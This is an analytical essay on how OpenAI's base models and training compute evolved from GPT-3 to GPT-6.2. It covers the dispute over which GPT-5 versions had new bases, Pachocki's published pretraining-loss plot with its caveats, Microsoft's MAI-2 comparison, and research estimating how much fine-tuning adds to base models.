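Another such step would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ operations or more. OpenAI probably could not have spared the chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 and probably more. Repeating GPT-4's run at 100 times the scale would take about 800,000 H100s, even though each is worth about three A100s. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments. Increasing compute 100-fold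 every two years requires ten times the capacity each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic. A 100-fold increase every three years might be feasible.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. It mainly attributes this to fine-tuning having become a much better use of extra compute. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on fine-tuning. After reasoning models arrived, tripling the compute for fine-tuning became at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to fine-tune, so tripling the fine-tuning would add $4 million, while tripling the pretraining would add $400 million.

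Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance, but it warns that this estimate comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. In the same illustration, the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI argues that it didn't have time. A large model is slow and expensive to run, so each reinforcement learning experiment takes longer, and the training problems also have to be designed and collected. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting something called GPT-5 since 2023. This account is plausible, but it is an inference from outside the company and covers only the final training run. Epoch AI believes that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute overall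 than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-5's training compute was less unusual among the best products than among GPT models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, which would make them about 56 times larger over the same period. So for a while the models with the most compute were not the best, and a forecaster who ranked developers by their largest run would have got the order wrong.

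Epoch AI did not expect this to last. It cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, fine-tuning that started at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it would then take as much additional compute as tripling pretraining. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It said the main risks to this forecast were shortages of good text or of problems for reinforcement learning.

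The forecast looks right so far, though the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about twice as much as GPT-5.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist attributes the company's rapid progress in pretraining during 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. None of this evidence includes the number of training operations. Even a confirmed rise in total compute would not show how much of the increase went into the base model, because, as Epoch AI's forecast allowed, the growth could have come from reinforcement learning alone. And if SemiAnalysis is right that GPT-5.5 was already a larger pretraining run, OpenAI had returned to scaling up pretraining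 several months before it released GPT-6.

### The OpenAI line from GPT-3 to GPT-6.2

In the table below, "confirmed" means that OpenAI or one of its employees has said whether the base was new. "Inferred" means that outsiders worked this out from the kinds of evidence described above, and "rumoured" means that the claim has no identifiable source. The earliest dates come from Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. The date for GPT-5.6 comes from Deutscher's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) was discussing GPT-6.2 as a new release on 17 November.

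| Model | Release | New base? | Training compute (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Yes | 3 × 10²³ | Confirmed |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | No, fine-tuned GPT-3 | | Confirmed |
| GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT | Late 2022 | Probably | | Inferred |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | 2–3 × 10²⁵ | Base confirmed, compute leaked |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Probably, new tokenizer | | Inferred |
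| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Yes, larger | Probably more than GPT-5 | Base confirmed, compute inferred |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Possibly GPT-4o's base, updated | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Inferred |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Probably the same as GPT-5 | | Inferred |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Disputed, later cutoff | | Inferred |
| GPT-5.3 | February 2026 | Disputed, lower loss | | Inferred |
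| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Probably not | | Rumoured |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes, probably larger | | Base confirmed, size inferred |
| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | Possibly, later cutoff | | Inferred |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Probably | | Inferred |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | Unclear | | Inferred |

The entry for GPT-5.6 is based on quizzes that put its knowledge cutoff at around February 2026, later than GPT-5.5's. Microsoft's statement about MAI-2 also compares it with "the GPT-5.6 Sol base model" (Sol is the main version of GPT-5.6). This shows that OpenAI has a separate loss figure for this base, but mid-training on GPT-5.5's base would also produce one.

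From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, OpenAI released nine numbered versions in about 15 months. Of the eight that followed GPT-5, only GPT-5.5 has a base that OpenAI's staff have clearly described as newly pretrained. If the other likely cases are also new, there were four or five new bases, or roughly one every three to four months. The estimated gain per base-model generation depends heavily on which count is right.

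### The dispute over the GPT-5 series

The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* gives no source for the claim in its title. The newsletter aicentral, in *A week of new models*, goes further, saying that every 5.x version before GPT-5.5 came from further post-training of the same base model. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.5*, says only that OpenAI reports a new base model, which agrees with Brockman's remark but doesn't establish which base models the earlier versions used.

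The base-model losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 do not fit the stronger claim. As Mowshowitz reads the plot, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, then began to improve with GPT-5.3. Because the figures are for base models, more fine-tuning of an unchanged base can't explain the improvement. Something about the base had changed by GPT-5.3, at least one version and about eleven weeks before GPT-5.5.

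Both accounts could be true if OpenAI mid-trained the existing base for GPT-5.3. A journalist could then correctly write that OpenAI had not retrained the base from scratch, and the plot would still show a better base. The test text makes this explanation more likely. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. Extra training on other code would still help a model predict that snapshot, and OpenAI had good reason to add code because GPT-5.3 came out as GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. If this is what happened, the improvement on ordinary prose should be much smaller.

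Alternatively, GPT-5.3 may have had a newly pretrained base of about the same size as the old one. SemiAnalysis calls GPT-5.5 OpenAI's "first new scale up in pre-training" since GPT-4.5 and adds, "sorry garlic doesn't count". Garlic was another OpenAI codename, and the aside suggests that OpenAI did a new pretraining run before Spud that SemiAnalysis did not regard as an increase in scale. Outlets repeating the story could easily have turned "first larger base" into "first retrained base".

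OpenAI would have had a financial reason to do this. Suppose a product costs $200 million a month to serve and a more efficient base would cut that by 30 percent. Saving $60 million a month would repay a $200 million pretraining run in under four months. The main argument against frequent retraining is that the developer has to repeat the fine-tuning on each new base and fix whatever the new product does worse than the old one.

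GPT-5.2 is hard to reconcile with this reading. Its later cutoff and higher price make it the more obvious candidate for a new base, yet the loss did not improve until GPT-5.3. GPT-5.2 may have been the old base with newer text added, or it may have had a new base that was smaller and more efficient but no better at predicting code. Equal loss does not show that two products share a base. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar values on the plot, but they are unlikely to be the same model because Brockman described GPT-5.5 as a new pretraining run.

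GPT-5.3 might also have come from an unfinished version of Spud. Developers can fine-tune and release a model before its pretraining ends if it already beats the old base. But an unfinished model has as many parameters as the finished one and costs as much to run, whereas GPT-5.4 sold for half the price of GPT-5.5. A smaller model trained on Spud's outputs would fit the prices better, though there is no direct evidence that OpenAI made one.

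A measurement error is a less plausible explanation. Critics have suggested that OpenAI may not have corrected the plot for its change of tokenizer. But OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, almost two years before GPT-5.3, so a missing correction could distort the comparison with GPT-4 but would not produce a break in early 2026.

GPT-5.5 was therefore probably OpenAI's first release on a larger base since GPT-4.5, though OpenAI had probably already changed the base in an earlier release. The evidence doesn't show whether GPT-5.3 came from mid-training an existing base or from a new base of similar size. Loss figures on ordinary prose and a comparison of glitch tokens in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 would help distinguish the two. The answer affects how quickly a rival could follow. Mid-training takes so little compute that a rival with a comparable base could try it within weeks, whereas matching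 a new base would probably take a full pretraining run.

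## OpenAI's published record of base-model loss from 2022 to 2026

Much of the argument over the GPT-5 series relies on one plot in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November 2026. The plot shows the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, all on the same text. Because the models were scored before fine-tuning, the plot is the most direct evidence of how much each new base model improved on the last. No other leading developer has published a comparable series.

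### What OpenAI measured and why it published the results

The test text is the snapshot of OpenAI's own code that it keeps out of its training data. According to an account of GPT-4.5's training by Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking training runs, OpenAI chose this text because models trained on the web have often seen the questions in public tests, or close variants of them. A better score on those tests may therefore only reflect memorization.

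Pachocki's own reason is that OpenAI now relies most on these numbers to judge its pretraining progress. He leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes predicting code a poor test of their general ability. He thinks a comparison on general text would still be informative.

He admits that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, but says developers urgently need shared safety measures. He also expects progress in pretraining to speed up. OpenAI's models had recently begun to solve a series of open mathematics problems, and he thinks AI could bring a similar "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027. A cap on training compute would not prevent such advances, because a better method lowers the loss without using more compute.

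### The values

Pachocki's text gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began solving the mathematics problems. Journalists read values from the plot to three decimals, and these round to the figures in the text. The entries below without decimals are inferences from Mowshowitz's description of the plot and a comparison by Microsoft. The two ranges also assume that the loss did not rise from one release to the next during 2026.

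| Base model | Release | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.986 | 2.68 | Text and plot |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | 2.49 | Text and plot |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Near GPT-4 | | Inferred |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Near GPT-5.5 | | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Near GPT-4 | | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 0.871 | 2.39 | Plot |
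| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.871 | 2.39 | Plot |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 | | Inferred |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Roughly 0.82 | 2.27 | Microsoft |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 | | Inferred |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | Plot |
| Unreleased model | | 0.732 | 2.08 | Plot |

GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 have the same value, which fits the rumour that GPT-5.4 reused its predecessor's base. GPT-6.2's value matches the mathematics model's, so they may also share a base.

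The perplexity column shows that predicting the next token of OpenAI's code was, in effect, as uncertain as a choice among 2.49 equally likely tokens for GPT-4's base and 2.14 for GPT-6.2's. Pachocki calls a base model a compressor, because a program can use its predictions to store text in less space, and the loss determines the compressed size. A file of 1,000 tokens would shrink to about 165 bytes with GPT-4's base and about 137 bytes with GPT-6.2's, which is 17 percent smaller. The gap in the probabilities the two models assign to a passage grows with its length. For a typical passage of 100 tokens, GPT-6.2's base assigns about four million times the probability that GPT-4's base does.

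### How fast the loss fell

The loss fell by 0.073 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in about a year, a rate of about 0.07 a year. Leaving out GPT-4.5, it fell by another 0.042 over almost three years, to GPT-5.3 Codex (about 0.014 a year), and then by 0.110 in the following nine months (about 0.15 a year). Mowshowitz reads the plot as showing that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4. If he is right, most of the 0.042 drop also came at once, with GPT-5.3.

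*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, fits two connected straight lines to the series, excluding the unreleased model. The fitted loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The table gives a ratio of about ten because its slow period starts at GPT-4, whereas METR's first line also covers the quick improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

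Both ratios compare 2026 with an unusually slow period. OpenAI finished training the GPT-3.5 base in early 2022 and GPT-4 in August of that year, but did not release GPT-4 until seven months later. Measured from the end of one training run to the end of the next, the first 0.073 drop took about half a year. The loss therefore fell roughly as fast in 2022 as in 2026, and much more slowly from 2023 to 2025.

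The slow period also partly reflects the size of the models OpenAI chose to release. Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who says the names Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra run from the smallest model to the largest, so some of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Astra's larger size. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests that GPT-4o is smaller than GPT-4. If a smaller model matches its predecessor's loss, pretraining has improved, but the plot doesn't show it. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the gains from larger training runs from the gains from better methods.

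Whether OpenAI's best base models have improved faster since early 2025 depends largely on GPT-4.5's loss. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's one large base model in the slow period, and Mowshowitz puts it near GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. If GPT-4.5's loss was 0.845, the middle of the range between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, then the loss of OpenAI's best released base model fell by 0.068 in the 23 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 0.084 in the 21 months from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2. The rate of improvement would then have risen by about a third, from 0.035 to 0.048 a year. It would have nearly tripled if GPT-4.5's loss was 0.87, and fallen if it was 0.82. The pace within 2026 is high on any of these values.

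### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

Pachocki thinks new abilities appear as the loss falls. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning well, and at losses below 0.8 OpenAI saw what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. At METR's rate, OpenAI's released models would enter that range in April 2027.

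He does not claim that anyone could have predicted which ability would arrive at which loss. The thresholds are weak evidence because he matched them to the abilities afterwards. Almost everything about the models improved over these years, so one could match a list of milestones to any measure that improved with them.

Mowshowitz draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same plot. Because the loss was flat before GPT-5.3, he credits post-training and reasoning with most of the progress in those years. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, lists o1-mini, an early reasoning model, at 136.6 in September 2024 and, in a later table, GPT-5.2 at 152.0 in December 2025. A change of at most a few hundredths in base-model loss is unlikely to explain that improvement.

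But his account probably gives pretraining too little credit. If OpenAI was making base models smaller at about the same loss, each answer took less compute, and so did reinforcement learning, which requires a model to write huge numbers of attempts. Better pretraining could then have made much of the progress in reasoning possible without lowering the loss. Pachocki describes another link between pretraining and reasoning, saying that GPT-4's skill with chains of thought led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Both accounts can be true if GPT-4's base model made reasoning training worthwhile and later work on that training produced most of the gains that users noticed.

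Pachocki thinks automation played a smaller part in the 2026 acceleration than OpenAI's long-term investments did, though AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. AI seems to have played a larger role at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of that increase. The two accounts are compatible because METR studied a different company and measured overall capability, which includes fine-tuning. Pachocki's account is also OpenAI's own, and the company has not published the compute figures outsiders would need to check it.

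### Could the plot be misleading?

The change of tokenizer at GPT-4o cannot explain the fall during 2026, but it could distort the comparison with GPT-4 if OpenAI did not correct for it. If the new tokens are 5 percent longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4's 0.913 would be equivalent to 0.959 with the new tokenizer, and the improvement by GPT-5.3 would be 0.088 instead of 0.042. Without a correction, the published figures would understate progress between 2023 and 2025, and the larger true improvement would weaken Mowshowitz's reading and make the later acceleration less abrupt than it looks. The effect may be small, since the new tokenizer saved the most tokens in languages other than English.

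According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also acknowledges that the amount of held-out text is small. This adds less random error than one might expect. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.005. The true error is larger because tokens in the same file resemble one another, but every model is tested on the same files, so much of the error cancels when we compare two models. Random error could blur the difference between neighbouring releases, but it is very unlikely to produce a fall of 0.11. A more serious risk is that OpenAI's researchers have used this text to choose between training methods for years and have gradually favoured methods that suit it.

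All of the text is code from one company, and a model could get better at predicting code without getting better at law or biology. Studies have found that openly available models that compress text well also tend to score well on a broad range of benchmarks, which gives some reassurance. Pachocki's best example of a new ability is in mathematics, which suggests that the improvement extends beyond programming. But mathematics resembles code in many ways, and OpenAI has not released a comparable series of losses for ordinary prose.

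OpenAI may also have lowered the loss simply by putting more code into the training data, as it may have done for GPT-5.3 Codex. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the unglamorous choices that can still bring gains. More code is a less convincing explanation for the whole fall in loss up to GPT-6.2, because OpenAI had also moved to larger base models by then.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports this and thinks it possible but doubtful. An artefact could arise because later models have seen newer software libraries, which makes recent code easier to predict. Later models can also take in more of a file at once, which helps if OpenAI tested each model at its full context length. But GPT-5.2 had both advantages over GPT-4 and still scored about the same, so neither effect seems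 large. An artefact would also have to appear suddenly in early 2026, just as OpenAI was returning to larger pretraining runs. A real improvement is the simpler explanation for most of the fall, though its exact size is uncertain.

Pachocki expects progress to look slower as the loss approaches its unknown floor, with each small gain then corresponding to a larger leap in intelligence. The floor also affects how impressive 2026 looks. We can get a rough idea by borrowing the exponent of 0.154 for the reducible part of the loss from the survey of scaling studies, although it comes from other kinds of text. If the floor is 0.5, the reducible loss fell from 0.371 at GPT-5.3 to 0.261 at GPT-6.2, and this would take about

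(0.371 / 0.261)^(1/0.154) ≈ 10

times the effective compute. If the floor is 0.65, the same fall takes almost 90 times. For comparison, compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving 2.7-fold a year would together give about seven times in nine months. With the lower floor, then, 2026 was only a little faster than the usual growth in compute and methods would predict, whereas with the higher floor it was far faster.

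The same calculation for the slow period gives only a two- to threefold increase in effective compute between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3. Better methods alone, improving at 2.7 times a year, should have increased it about 18-fold in that period. This is another reason to think that OpenAI used much of its progress to make base models cheaper.

Even a perfect measurement of loss would not show what caused the new abilities. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics problems but asks how much of the connection exists because everything tends to improve over time. OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning while the loss fell. A lower loss is not enough by itself. GPT-4.5's base predicted code about as well as GPT-5.5's, but OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without reasoning training, and it was far worse at mathematics. Pachocki's claim is better supported for base models in general,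 because when researchers raise the compute in controlled scaling experiments, the loss falls and scores on many tests rise. The specific threshold at 0.76 needs a more direct test, in which OpenAI gives two bases with different losses the same fine-tuning and sets both the same problems.

A model can also have lower loss than another on the same test but be less accurate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports the objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives the mathematical reason that a more confident new model gets a better perplexity score only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Suppose one model ranks the right token first in eight cases out of ten, with a probability of 0.6, but gives it only 0.001 in the other two.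 Its loss is 1.79. Another model ranks the right token first in only six cases, with a probability of 0.5, and gives it 0.2 in the other four. Its loss is lower, at 1.06, although it is right less often. Differences this extreme are unlikely between two good base models, but the example shows why slightly lower loss does not guarantee a better model.

It is also unclear how far the 2026 improvement has carried over into everyday work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete inside the company with 80 percent success. That length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark tasks had predicted. This is a reason for caution about the more dramatic readings of the plot, but it doesn't show that better base models have stopped helping, since the forecasts were very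 fast and real projects have obstacles that a better predictor may not remove.

### Microsoft's result on the same test

Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman reports a log-perplexity of 0.819 and puts it "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base. The usual obstacles to comparing two companies' losses do not apply, because the test text is the same and MAI-2 uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models. The comparison still relies on Microsoft's own measurement and on Microsoft having kept OpenAI's code out of its training data.

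This is probably the cleanest comparison of base models from two developers so far. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), Microsoft's model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token, and Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September 2026. Microsoft therefore had a base model comparable to GPT-5.6's about three months after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The true delay is longer, because OpenAI must have finished pretraining some time before the release.

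At 16-bit precision, the chips could have done at most about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. At a third of their maximum speed, they would have done 4.4 × 10²⁵, only about twice the lower estimate for GPT-4. MAI-2's loss is 0.094 below GPT-4's, which corresponds to 5 to 18 times the effective compute under the two floors used above. Better methods and data therefore probably contributed more than the extra operations did.

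However, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, according to Exame, and it remains OpenAI's main cloud partner. A rival without that access might have needed more time or compute. MAI-2 was also still in post-training when Microsoft announced it in October, so Microsoft had matched GPT-5.6's base model but did not have a finished product that matched GPT-5.6.

Most developers cannot repeat this comparison, because they use other tokenizers and have no access to OpenAI's code. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which removes the tokenizer problem, and agreeing on new test sets. Mowshowitz would at first accept each company's losses on its own test, since these would at least show how quickly its base models improve. He has called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, but notes that Anthropic is in a legally required quiet period until 14 December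 2026, after recently selling shares to the public.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. PYMNTS points out that he doesn't propose a value for the limit or a date.

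## The same model tested before and after instruction and preference tuning

The cleanest way to measure the effect of fine-tuning is to test the same model before and after it. Both versions have the same pretraining, so any difference in their scores comes from the tuning.

The main difficulty is that a base model can fail a question it is able to answer. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, presumably because writing exercises on the web often come in lists. When they asked what a list in a short program was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options, although it did answer the question on about half of its attempts. A tuned model that answers every time is more useful, but a better prompt can produce some of that gain without any training. Researchers therefore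 also test the base model with a better prompt, usually one that contains a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). If they put little effort into that prompt, tuning will seem to add more than it does.

Mid-training on instructions and worked answers has the opposite effect, because the "before" score then includes some of the benefit of fine-tuning.

### InstructGPT and GPT-4

The frog story comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to about 33,000 requests, and the researchers used these rankings for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They did this for three sizes of GPT-3,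 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Raters preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to the untuned 175-billion-parameter one, which is over 100 times as large, even when the larger model had solved examples in its prompt. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose the tuned one 85 percent of the time against plain GPT-3 and 71 percent of the time against GPT-3 with solved examples, or odds of 5.7 to 1 and 2.4 to 1. On the logarithmic scale used for chess ratings, adding solved examples to the prompt closed about half of the gap between plain GPT-3 and the tuned model.

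Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, which suggests that the model had not just learned its trainers' tastes. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT added information that was not in the text 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

The tuned models scored lower than GPT-3 on two sets of reading questions (SQuAD and DROP), on choosing the sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and on translating French into English. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced these drops and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the other three scores stayed below GPT-3's.

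Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different large collection of public benchmark tasks. Raters preferred InstructGPT, which was trained on a much smaller set of examples that resembled real requests, to these models 78 and 79 percent of the time. Classification and question answering, which are common in such benchmarks, made up only about 18 percent of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

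OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made a similar comparison for a much stronger model. The base model averaged 73.7 percent on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, and the tuned model averaged 74.0 percent. But tuning damaged the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. The base model came close to this standard, and the tuned model fell well short of it. A likely reason is that pretraining penalises inaccurate probabilities on every token, while preference tuning rewards responses that people like, whether or not the probabilities behind them are accurate.

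The two studies found very different gains from tuning because they measured different things. InstructGPT's raters judged whether a response did what the customer wanted, and by that measure tuning was worth more than a hundredfold increase in model size. In the other study, tuning added 0.3 percentage points on a multiple-choice exam, which mostly tests what a model knows and which even an untuned model can answer by picking the most likely letter. Tuning made the models far more useful but hardly changed what they knew, which also fits InstructGPT's flat or lower scores on many benchmarks.

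I would not stretch the exam result much further than that.

Base models need less help with multiple-choice questions than with any other format, and an average can hide gains and losses on individual exams. OpenAI had also not yet trained its models to reason at length.

### Converting the gains into training compute

Rater preferences and exam points have no common scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring every improvement by the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Take a model trained with C operations and apply the improvement. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score:

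compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example from Davidson and colleagues uses GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. OpenAI also trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether a proposed solution is correct. When the verifier picked the best of 100 attempts, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that had no verifier. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's compute-equivalent gain is more than 26.

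Training the verifier took about 0.05 percent as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. The verifier learned from 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens per solution, or 150 million tokens in total, while GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion. Answering a problem with the verifier, however, took about 200 times as much computation as answering without it.

The paper covers prompting, tools and software built around the model, as well as fine-tuning. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The one-time training cost was typically below 1 percent of the cost of pretraining.

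| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (a prompt to reason step by step) | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Toolformer (fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic, none on translation | 0.1% | 1× |
| Verifier | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
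| Minerva (further training on cleaned scientific text) | About 5 on easier tests, over 67 on harder ones | 10% | 1× |
| Orca (imitating a stronger model's explanations) | About 10 | 2.5% | 1× |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many benchmarks | 0.3% | 1× |

The measured gain from fine-tuning InstructGPT depends heavily on the test. The figure of 3,900 comes from multiplying a gain of 30 from human demonstrations by a gain of 130 from reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic because it is based on rater preference, which the training optimised. The amount of compute used for fine-tuning is also uncertain. OpenAI's figures imply that the version that mixed in pretraining text used 1.6 percent as much compute as pretraining.

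A high gain can also mean that extra compute does little for the test in question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Davidson and colleagues credit InstructGPT with a gain of over 130 because the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the untuned 175-billion one. But Ouyang and colleagues found that one version of their tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on this test than the untuned model of the same size. If Davidson and colleagues used that version, the small untuned model must also have beaten the large one, and the gain came from the larger model's lower score rather than from tuning.

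The estimates come from other researchers' published results, and people who invent a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best. The chain-of-thought comparison used Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had trained on too little text for its size, so extra compute looked less useful and the prompt looked better. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple curve to Minerva's results on hard mathematics, they got a gain of 1,200,000 for cleaned data combined with a vote among many answers, which they regard as implausible. The paper is good evidence that cheap changes after pretraining can greatly improve performance on particular tasks, but it gives no reliable figure for how much fine-tuning adds overall.

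### An attempt to fit a trend

Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how fast these gains grow. They listed techniques published between 2020 and late 2023, guessed each one's gain on an "average task", and guessed how well it combines with earlier techniques of the same type. To combine the types, they counted the largest gain in full, raised the next largest to the power 0.6, the next to 0.6², and so on. Their last totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for ways of choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps) and 16 for tools. Together these give

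169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 46,000

The fitted trend is a tenfold increase a year. If fine-tuning really improved that fast, it would outpace pretraining methods, which improve two- to sixfold a year.

But the constant of 0.6 is a guess. With 0.3, the same five totals combine to about 1,200, and with 0.8 they combine to about 2.4 million. The yearly increase ranges from fourfold to fortyfold across the values Lifland and colleagues consider defensible. They also did not hold inference compute constant, so part of the trend comes from newer techniques that use more computation on each answer. Only one of the five totals is mainly about fine-tuning.

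Lifland and colleagues describe the work as unfinished, say that it needs experiments, and recommend that later studies mostly track raw performance instead. They also expect a limit to how much a base model can be improved after pretraining, and suggest that no amount of such improvement would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. A trend fitted to techniques that different teams applied to different models can't show how close any one base model is to its limit.

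It is also unclear whether better base models gain more from the same tuning. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more, for example from chain of thought and learning to use tools. Lifland and colleagues mention an OpenAI statement that GPT-4 gains less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does. Fine-tuning would widen the leader's advantage in base models if better models gain more from it, and narrow that advantage if they gain less.

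### Does tuning only bring out what is already there?

Large gains from so little training suggest that the base model already had most of the ability. The best-known evidence for this is the LIMA study (Zhou et al., 2023), which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and responses, with no preference tuning. Raters judged the tuned model's responses as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of comparisons. A thousand examples can contain only a small part of the model's knowledge, so nearly all of it must have come from pretraining.

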